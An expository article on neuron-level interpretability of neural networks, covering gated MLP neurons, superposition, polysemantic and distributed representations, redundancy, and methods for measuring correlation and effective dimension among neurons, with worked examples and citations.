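# Entangled representations and correlated neurons in large networks, and what they do to neuron-level analysis

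## What is a neuron, and what would it mean for one neuron to stand for one thing?

Neuron-level analysis is the study of an artificial neural network one neuron at a time. Such a network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Thousands or millions of small units carry out this arithmetic. They are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain, and each outputs a single number. If each number tracked one thing that a person could name, someone could understand a network, repair it or vouch for its safety by examining its neurons one by one. Real networks fit this picture only in part. One neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, one piece of information is often spread across many neurons, and the outputs of some neurons rise and fall together so closely that it is hard to tell which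 neuron matters.

### From a weighted sum to a gated neuron

In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight learned in training, adds the products, and passes the total through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. Without the nonlinearity, each output of a stack of layers would just be a weighted sum of the original inputs. The classic choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1 outputs 2 on inputs 5 and 3. On inputs 3 and 5 the total is −2, so it outputs 0. This neuron detects when the first input is larger than the second. The number a neuron outputs on a given input is its activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero.

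A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this vector as a running sum in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately, and both add their outputs to the stream. The neurons discussed here are in the middle of the MLP block.

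Most of these neurons are now more complex than the ReLU neuron. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested layers in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinearity and multiplies the results. With the same number of parameters, the SwiGLU variant reduced log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, but the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

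For a single gated neuron the arithmetic is:

*g* = *w*_gate · *x*  and  *u* = *w*_in · *x*

*a* = *s*(*g*) × *u*

Here *x* is the residual stream after a rescaling step. Each dot product measures how far the stream points along that weight vector. The function *s* is Swish, *s*(*g*) = *g* × σ(*g*), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Swish is close to *g* for large positive *g* and close to zero for large negative *g*, which is why people speak of a gate that opens and shuts. The neuron then adds *a* × *w*_out to the stream. Since *w*_out is fixed, the neuron can affect the rest of the model only by moving the stream forwards or backwards along one line.

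For example, when *g* = 3, the gate is open and *s*(*g*) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 if *u* = 2 and about −5.7 if *u* = −2. When *g* = −3, the gate is nearly shut and *s*(*g*) is about −0.14, so *u* = 2 gives an activation of only −0.28. A gated neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, can therefore have a large activation of either sign. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) conclude that one neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. They also point out that flipping the signs of both *w*_in and *w*_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which sign goes with which function is an accident of training.

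Researchers call the two signs of a neuron's activation its poles, and the two can be quite separate detectors. When the gate is well open, *a* is roughly *g* × *u*, which equals ((*u* + *g*)² − (*u* − *g*)²) / 4. A large positive activation therefore needs a stream that lies along the sum of the two reading vectors, and a large negative one needs a stream that lies along their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that these two directions are nearly perpendicular, and therefore counts every neuron as two units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) traces a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" only through its negative pole. An analyst who looked only at positive activations would miss this function.

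### Four animals on four neurons, or on two

The "thing" a neuron might stand for is called a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". This definition is usable but a little imprecise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to write a satisfactory definition. They considered three and did not firmly commit to any of them.

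Suppose a network has to tell four animals apart. It could give each animal a neuron of its own, or it could get by with two neurons, A and B, and use their combinations:

| Animal | Four neurons | Neurons A and B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 |
| horse | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 |
| cow | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 |

The four-neuron scheme is a local code, with one neuron for each feature. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the idea that real networks work this way the "local representation" hypothesis. The two-neuron scheme is a distributed code, in which several neurons together represent each feature and you can't tell which animal is present from any single neuron.

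The saving grows quickly, since ten on-off neurons can distinguish 1,024 items, but it makes combinations ambiguous and limits what the next layer can detect. The local code can represent a dog and a horse at once as 0 1 1 0, but in the two-neuron code, combining them gives 1 1, which is the code for a cow. From the local code, a later neuron can pick out any group of animals with a weighted sum and a threshold. From the two-neuron code, it can pick out "horse or cow" using A alone, but it can't pick out "cat or cow", because no weights and threshold put 0 0 and 1 1 on one side and 0 1 and 1 0 on the other.

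Neuron A fires only for horses and cows, the two farm animals. It has one clean meaning if "farm animal" counts as a single concept, but mixes two if each species is a separate concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real neurons: whether a neuron appears to stand for one thing can depend on what the analyst counts as a single concept. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of representation that are both called "distributed". In the first, one neuron stands for "green" and another for "square", so a green square is represented by two neurons, but each can be interpreted alone. In the second, the network assigns combinations arbitrarily, as with neuron B (dogs and cows), so we can learn little from a single neuron.

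Olah's note also warns about probes, which are simple classifiers, usually weighted sums, that researchers train to read a feature from activations. A probe trained to find "farm animal" in the four-neuron code will succeed perfectly by adding the horse neuron to the cow neuron, although nothing in that code stands for farm animals in general. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

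### Why a neuron is more than an arbitrary direction

The activations of a layer form a vector, and each neuron is one axis of that vector's space. A feature could lie along any direction in the space, so anyone who accepts distributed codes might ask why individual neurons deserve attention.

Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, in which a nonlinearity distinguishes the axes from all other directions. A word embedding, the vector that represents a word at the input, has no privileged basis if later layers read it only through weighted sums. Rotating the vector and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read it changes the axes but not what the model computes. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each axis separately. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0),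 which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron has a meaning, but doesn't guarantee that it has one.

Arora and colleagues have evidence that the privilege matters in practice. They asked how few units Llama 3.1 8B needs to get the verb right after phrases such as "The parents" (*are*, not *is*). They ranked the units by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular output. In its basic form, attribution is the unit's activation multiplied by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes, so an activation of 4 with a gradient of 0.5 gives an attribution of 2. They then kept the top-ranked units and ablated the rest. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with either zero or its average over a set of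 inputs, to see what changes. (Zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that no real input produces.) The sets they needed were about a hundred times smaller when the units were neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP block's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed. They suspect that the nonlinearity is the reason. Whatever the reason, the size of the gap makes it hard to regard neurons as an arbitrary set of axes.

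### Polysemantic, distributed, correlated

Three conditions make it harder to interpret neurons one at a time, and people often confuse them. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. A feature is distributed when several neurons together represent it. Neurons are correlated when their activations rise and fall together over some set of inputs. Any one of these conditions can occur without the other two.

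Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on French text, 2 on computer code and 3 on text that contains both. The neuron is only polysemantic if it represents these two features, no other neuron represents either of them, and no other neuron's output is correlated with its own.

An example of a feature that is only distributed is harder to construct, because two neurons that carry the same feature are usually correlated. Time of day works if two neurons output the coordinates of the hour hand on a 24-hour dial: (1, 0) at midnight, (0, 1) at six in the morning, (−1, 0) at noon and (0, −1) at six in the evening. Each neuron carries only this feature, but neither is enough to tell the time alone, since the first outputs 0 at both six in the morning and six in the evening, and the second outputs 0 at both midnight and noon. Over these four times, the correlation between the two neurons is zero.

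Two neurons can be correlated simply because the things they stand for tend to occur together. For example, one neuron might stand for "French" and another for "contains an accented letter". If four of ten texts are French with accents, one is English with the word "café", and five are neither French nor accented, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.82. With ten other texts, two French with accents, two French without, three English with accents and three English without, the correlation is zero, even though the network hasn't changed. Correlation depends on the inputs as well as the neurons, so a correlation figure means little unless one knows which inputs produced it.

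Features are entangled when they share neurons and nobody can read or change one feature through those neurons without involving the others. In the simple case of the neuron for French and code, zeroing it removes both. More often, each neuron carries several features and each feature is spread over several neurons. Let *F* be 1 on French text and *C* be 1 on code, and let two neurons output *F* + *C* and *F* − *C*. A later layer can recover French as half the sum of the two outputs and code as half their difference. On a purely French text, both neurons output 1, so the layer recovers 1 for French and 0 for code. If the first neuron is ablated to zero, the layer instead recovers 0.5 for French and −0.5 for code, and the value for code corresponds to nothing in the text. If French and code are equally common, the two neurons are also uncorrelated, so a search for correlated neurons would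 miss this pair.

### Read, remove, certify

People want to use neuron-level analysis to read each neuron, remove the bad ones and certify the rest. Reading is most useful when the neurons at both ends of a connection have one meaning each, because the weight between them can then be read as a statement such as "wheels count towards cars". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Removal also assumes that the unwanted behaviour depends on a few neurons that do nothing else useful. Certification means proving limits on what a network can do, often by bounding each neuron's activation over all permitted inputs, but these bounds can be too loose when neurons are correlated. If two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference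 is always 0, but their separate ranges only show that it lies between −1 and 1.

The number of neurons to study has also grown. Olah and colleagues worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, and proposed to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Qwen3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has 442,368 neurons. The *Neuron Persona Library*, which catalogues the model's replies when each neuron is pushed up and then down, has 884,736 entries, two for each neuron.

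Many neurons in InceptionV1 could be interpreted individually. Olah and colleagues found neurons for curves at particular angles and for dog heads in any pose, and could often trace how the network built one from another. They also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared property, such as a sleek outline, to explain the response. This neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity, and superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, became the standard explanation. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has since changed position. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its classic examples from image models, and that most neurons in modern language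 models are readable too. The claim about language models is disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged, though these make up a smaller share of the model's neurons.

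## Why do networks spread one feature over many neurons?

The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, so features share neurons. But features can also share neurons by accident or because they occur in the same inputs, and a layer with more neurons than it needs may carry the same information several times. The cause matters because widening a layer should reduce mixing that comes from a shortage of neurons but will increase spreading that comes from copying.

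### Three features in two dimensions

In a space of *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent many more than *n* features, each with its own direction. These features interfere with one another, because reading one also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

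Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in toy networks that squeeze a list of made-up features into a shorter vector and then try to recover the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* holds the feature values, and each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* points along each direction, and *b* holds one learned constant per feature. The features are sparse, meaning each one is zero on most inputs.

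Take three features and a vector *h* of only two numbers. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best way to fit in all three is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. With *b* set to zero, the network recovers the following:

| Active features | *h* | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
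|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes all the interference because it is negative. When two are active, the network recovers each at half its true value, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Neither number in *h* corresponds to a single feature. The second, for example, is positive for the second feature and negative for the third.

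Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features are active at the same time. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The alternative is to give two of the features a dimension each and always guess the average value, *p*, for the third. This has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), while the triangle's is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The triangle has the lower error only when *p* is below 1/3. Its error is about 65 times smaller if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, but more than twice as large if each is active on half of them.

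Elhage and colleagues saw a similar switch in networks they trained. When the networks had two dimensions and five dense features of different importance, they gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them. Without the final ReLU, they never represented more than two, because a linear readout can't discard interference, and the interference from an extra feature always raises the loss by at least as much as representing that feature lowers it. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analysed the same trade-off as the division of a limited capacity among features, and reported that features of similar importance were more likely to end up in superposition.

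The two numbers in *h* are not neurons in the strict sense, because no nonlinearity acts on them. Elhage and colleagues therefore also tried a ReLU on the hidden layer, with ten features and five neurons. The features then lined up with the neurons. As the features became sparser, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several, and some networks had both kinds of neuron. This proves that superposition can occur, but the networks are so small that Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real ones.

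### Sharing without a shortage

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* traces some of them to the random initial weights. By chance, each feature starts out slightly correlated with some neurons, and training strengthens these links. If training also rewards sparse activations, the neuron with the strongest link tends to end up representing the whole feature by itself. A neuron that happens to have the strongest link to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may end up representing both.

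With *m* neurons, any two features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/*m*. Since *n* features make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, there should be about *n*²/2*m* such collisions. About half of them last. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, each looks like the other, and training separates them. If they push it in opposite directions, the interference is negative and the ReLU at the output removes it, as in the triangle. That leaves about *n*²/4*m* shared neurons. For 256 features, this is 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and four in a network of 4,096, which has 16 neurons per feature. Experiments over this range of sizes agreed with the formula fairly closely.

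However, every training input in these experiments contained exactly one feature, so the network never had to read two features from a shared neuron at the same time, and sharing did not hurt its performance. In ordinary text, many features are active together, so training would push features apart when their collisions cause errors. Nobody has established how many accidental collisions survive in a large language model.

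Features may also fail to line up with the neurons. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes makes neurons polysemantic without any superposition. For example, the two neurons that output *F* + *C* and *F* − *C* for French and code both respond to both features, even though there are only two features and their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. So a polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence that a network has more features than neurons.

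### Copies that average out noise

A network may also spread a feature over many neurons because a layer has more neurons than it needs. Suppose *k* neurons all carry the same signal *f*, each with its own noise, so that neuron *i* outputs *f* + *e*ᵢ. If the noise terms are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*k*. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, so averaging divides it by √*k*. A hundred copies, for example, cut the noise to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce noise that all the copies share.

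Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found this pattern in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They picked some of the layer's neurons at random, set all the others to zero, and measured how well the network still worked without any retraining. Above a certain number of neurons, three things happened:

- The network still classified almost all of its training images correctly.
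- Weighted sums of the chosen neurons could reconstruct the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly.
- The small errors in that reconstruction were almost uncorrelated from one neuron to the next, as independent noise would be.

They call a group of this size a clone. A clone took about 50 of 512 neurons in a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, about 100 of 512 on CIFAR10 (small photographs in 10 categories), and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR100 (the same with 100 categories). The CIFAR10 layer had room for about five clones, enough to divide the noise by about 2.2. Once the number of neurons kept exceeded the size of one clone, the test error fell towards that of a large ensemble of networks, and the remaining gap shrank as one over the square root of the number kept. One would expect this if each additional group were a fresh measurement of the same features.

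A clone is a group of neurons, and an individual neuron in it need not have a match elsewhere. The information is spread through the layer, so almost any large enough random group of neurons can serve as a clone, and the researchers did not have to search for particular ones.

Clones formed only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training data. When Doimo and colleagues stopped training early or left out the penalty, even very wide layers didn't split into clones. Large language models never come close to predicting their training text without error, so they probably don't contain clones of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, mentions another source of redundancy, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. A feature that depended on a single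 neuron would be lost whenever that neuron was off, so dropout favours networks with backups.

### Features that occur together

Features in real data are often correlated. Photographs that contain fur tend to contain ears and eyes too, while windows and doors tend to appear with corners. Elhage and colleagues built such groups of features into their artificial data. When the network had enough dimensions, it gave features from the same group perpendicular directions. With fewer dimensions, it placed their directions close together. With fewer still, it merged two features *a* and *b* into the single direction (*a* + *b*)/√2 and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where they interfere but seldom do harm.

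A network that is short of room can mix features in two ways. It can combine unrelated features that rarely appear together, such as cat faces and car fronts, or features that usually do, such as fur and ears. A person may not recognise the second kind as a mixture.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that whether two features mix depends on how often they occur together, not on their correlation. Two independent features that each occur in 90% of inputs occur together in 81% of inputs but have a correlation of zero. Two features that occur only in the same 1% of inputs have a correlation of 1. By this argument, the first pair is more likely to mix. The result is a theorem about sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few items from a large learned dictionary, and it may not hold for a model's own neurons.

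### Were the classic examples misread?

All of this assumes that the mixtures people saw in real networks were real. Cammarata now doubts that, at least for InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Olah found the best-known examples. In one, a circuit seemed to pass information from a car neuron into a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* described this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could read it back. But superposition is useful only if something reads the combination, and Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does. It was also the only circuit of its kind that they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

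Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to arbitrary packing. During training, a neuron that detects one feature extends to a related one, and then extends again from there. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, even though each step between them was small.

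Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the kind of architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the training data and network size the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were in the retrained network. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

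The retraining result is the hardest of these arguments to reconcile with the standard account. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess in the last layer, changing the architecture at a fixed size should not have removed it, and the smallest networks should have been full of neurons that mix unrelated features. The implications for language models are less clear, because InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, which probably takes far fewer features than predicting arbitrary text.

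Recursive generalization is harder to test, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas after the fact. The steps count as evidence only if they appear in the right order in snapshots from training. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow this way, and says that even the least legible ones in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

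### Storing features and computing with them

Another dissent concerns where superposition can be useful in a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons that read from and write to the stream. The claim is limited to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

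The main reason is noise. As a rough illustration, two random directions in a space of *m* dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√*m*, so the interference from *k* other active features adds up to about √(*k*/*m*). With 100 active features in a stream of 4,096 numbers, this is 0.16, against a signal of 1. A neuron with a suitable threshold can ignore noise of that size and pass on a clean result. But if the neurons also hold their features in superposition, they add more interference, and the next layer receives a noisier stream. If each of 32 layers added independent noise of 0.16 and nothing removed it, the total would be about 0.88, nearly as large as the signal. Neurons could use some of their capacity to correct these errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably not be worth the capacity.

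Storing features also differs from computing with them. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has to process two quantities, 1 and −1, for which the correct outputs are 1 and 0. If it receives their sum, it outputs ReLU(0) = 0, and no later layer can recover the lost 1 from that neuron. Sparse features make such clashes rare but don't eliminate them. Shi and colleagues report a theorem that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs a wider layer to compute every task in the family than to only store the answers.

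Linsefors also thinks the stream needs compression more than the neurons do. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 108 neurons for each of the 4,096 numbers in its stream. Linsefors's last piece of evidence comes from VPD, a method that splits a model's trained weights into components. It yielded fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks, whereas heavy packing should produce more components than neurons.

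Some toy networks seem to compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of their inputs and concluded that simple circuits can share neurons. Shi and colleagues review explicit constructions that do the same. These results show that such computation is possible, but not that training a language model produces it. Another toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to a set-up that unintentionally mixed some of the inputs into the target answers. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

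There is little disagreement about the residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the opposite view of neurons, that each one contributes to several features depending on the context. They agree, though, that features must fit into a low-dimensional stream, and that this creates connections between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, many connections linked features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Their view of neurons is an assumption rather than a finding, so it isn't evidence against Linsefors.

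### What forced compression looks like

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 neurons, and a rule kept only the eight largest activations on each token. With so few neurons active at a time, each had to specialise. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use only that description to judge which of 20 other passages would activate it. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

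Next they trained an ordinary, dense block of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of the sparse blocks, which had 8,192. They measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. These figures are consistent, because if each of the 8,192 sparse neurons corresponds to 20 dense neurons, each dense neuron corresponds to an average of 160 sparse neurons.

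The mixtures look like the ones that superposition predicts. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". But co-occurrence also affected how features were mixed. Korznikov and colleagues compared how pairs of sparse neurons were distributed over the dense ones, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. It averaged 0.29 for pairs that often fired together and 0.44 for pairs that tended not to. This agrees with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where features that occur together moved close to each other when dimensions were scarce.

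The dense neurons also wrote blends to the stream. Each one's output vector resembled a weighted average of the vectors of the sparse neurons it stood in for, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If a neuron in a real model has an output vector that blends unrelated concepts, it should add several of them whenever it fires. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If their way of reading output vectors can be trusted, the neurons they studied are very different from the dense ones.

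The experiment shows what happens when a network has to compress, but not whether language models do so. The dense block had to reproduce the work of all 8,192 sparse neurons, whereas a small network trained on text could instead learn fewer and coarser features, as Cammarata's small image classifiers did. Another result in the study complicates the standard account. An ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per block, as many as the sparse one, scored only 67% on the description test, even though it had enough neurons for a clean solution. It may have used the extra width to represent more features, or ordinary training may not push features onto separate neurons strongly enough.

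### Telling the causes apart

The proposed causes differ in which features they put together and in what should happen when a layer gets wider:

| Cause | Features that share a neuron | In a wider layer |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | mostly unrelated ones that seldom occur together | less sharing |
| Chance | arbitrary ones | less sharing, but some even with room to spare |
| Redundancy | none need to | more copies of each feature |
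| Co-occurrence | ones that often occur together | separate neurons for each |
| Recursive generalization | a concept and its offshoots | narrower concepts |

Retraining the same network from a different random start would help identify groupings that arise by chance, since these should change each time. The test is imperfect because groupings due to superposition may not recur exactly, though they should partly recur, since Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share neurons. Snapshots during training would test recursive generalization, which requires the related offshoots to appear one after another. Under the other accounts, a neuron could acquire two unrelated features in any order or have both from the beginning.

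Shi and colleagues count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. A long list of things that excite a neuron is not enough to show this. The rotated pair for French and code fails the first requirement. The car in the dog neurons arguably fails the second, if no decoder can recover it. These requirements are hard to check in a language model because nobody has the true list of features, so researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions from the same activations.

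*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a confound in measures of polysemanticity. A neuron may appear to mix unrelated concepts only because the inputs that activate it share a word. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank".

Korznikov and colleagues have already released 35 models that could be used for some of these tests. The models have between 256 and 16,384 neurons per block, with snapshots at every tenth of training, and seven of them are ordinary dense models. Researchers could use the set to study how mixtures change with width and how they develop during training, but not the role of chance, because all 35 models started from the same random seed.

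## How is correlation between neurons measured, and how much of it is there?

Researchers usually use the Pearson correlation to measure how closely two neurons' activations vary together. They record both neurons on the same tokens, rescale each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, multiply the two values at each token, and average the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of one neuron's variance that a linear function of the other can account for, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81% of the variance and a correlation of 0.3 to 9%.

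The neurons of Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs, too many to examine individually, so published figures are summaries. They range from a claim that 85% of the neurons in BERT, an early language model, are redundant to a finding that about 1% of the neurons in a GPT-2 model recur when someone retrains it. Much of this variation arises because the researchers counted different things.

### The same neurons on different inputs

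The triangle code, which fits three features into two numbers, shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Treat the two numbers as neurons:

*n*₁ = *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₃

*n*₂ = 0.87*x*₂ − 0.87*x*₃

Suppose the three features are independent and equally common, each with a variance of 1. The second feature lowers *n*₁ and raises *n*₂, which adds −0.43 to their covariance (the average product of their deviations from the mean). The third feature lowers both, which adds +0.43. The two contributions cancel, so the neurons are uncorrelated.

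In a dataset where the third feature never occurs, the covariance is −0.43, the variances are 1.25 and 0.75, and the correlation is −0.43/√(1.25 × 0.75), or about −0.45. The first two features are still independent, so this correlation comes entirely from the second feature, which both neurons carry.

The measured correlation also depends on which neurons are compared. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports a mean correlation of about 0.24 between neurons selective for the same semantic role, such as the doer of an action, and about 0.10 between neurons selective for different roles. Some of that gap is expected, because neurons chosen for responding to the same role will tend to vary together on sentences where that role varies. A correlation of 0.24 is still weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

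Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used a much higher threshold, counting two MLP neurons as redundant if their correlation was above 0.8 or below -0.8. They suspected that storing a model's weights at lower precision would make more neurons identical. But Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had more redundant pairs at full precision, and in Llama-2-7B the difference was minor.

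Counts like these can include neurons that do almost nothing. In the first block of Phi-2, 21.5% of the neurons stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input. Because the Pearson correlation rescales each neuron's outputs, two nearly silent neurons can correlate as strongly as two that strongly affect the model's output. The correlation can also be zero for neurons that always fire together. For example, two neurons might fire only on French and code, with one outputting 1 on French and −1 on code, and the other outputting 1 on both. Their correlation is zero if French and code are equally common and never mixed. This matters for gated neurons, whose positive and negative outputs often have different functions.

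### Counting the dimensions a layer uses

Instead of looking at pairs, one can ask how many independent directions the activations of a whole group fill. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix give the variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, is

(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues).

If every pair among four neurons has a correlation of 0.9, their correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, for the direction in which all four rise together, and three eigenvalues of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The effective dimension is 4²/(3.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 16/13.72, or about 1.17, so the four neurons behave almost like one. Four uncorrelated neurons would have an effective dimension of 4.

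For *n* neurons the formula can also be written as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *q*),

where *q* is the average squared correlation between different neurons. This form makes it clear that weak correlations add up in a wide layer. If *q* is 0.01, as it would be if every correlation were 0.1, ten neurons have an effective dimension of 9.2, but 3,072 neurons have one of only 97. A low score for a layer therefore doesn't imply that any two of its neurons are near copies. Too little data also lowers the score, because chance correlations between independent neurons average about 1/*N* when squared, where *N* is the number of tokens. With 3,072 independent neurons and only 3,072 tokens, the effective dimension would come out at about half its true value.

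Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style models with MLP blocks of different widths. In a 250-million-parameter model with 3,072 neurons per layer, the effective dimension was 29. An entropy-based measure, which gives more weight to directions with little variance, was 717. (For the four neurons above, the entropy measure would be 1.42 and the effective dimension 1.17.) When they widened the layers from 768 to 6,144 neurons, the effective dimension rose from 20 to 80, with large swings in between, and the entropy measure rose from 221 to 1,777. They conclude that extra width mostly adds directions with little variance.

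The choice between the two numbers depends on whether those faint directions matter. A rare feature has little variance because it is rare, so an effective dimension of 29 doesn't mean that the layer represents only 29 things. The figure also comes from the unscaled covariance matrix, so neurons with large activations count for more. Suppose 100 neurons are independent, 99 with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 10,000. Their effective dimension is 100 from the correlation matrix and 1.02 from the covariance matrix. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses another participation ratio, with each neuron's total squared activation in place of the eigenvalues. That version detects a few neurons with outsized activations but doesn't measure correlation, since two identical neurons count as two.

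Results are very different for smaller groups of neurons. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) examined the neurons that matter most for predicting rare tokens in Pythia and GPT-2 models. Their effective dimension was 72–81% of the number of neurons, compared with 82–90% for random groups. The rare-token neurons were somewhat more coordinated than random groups, but far from identical.

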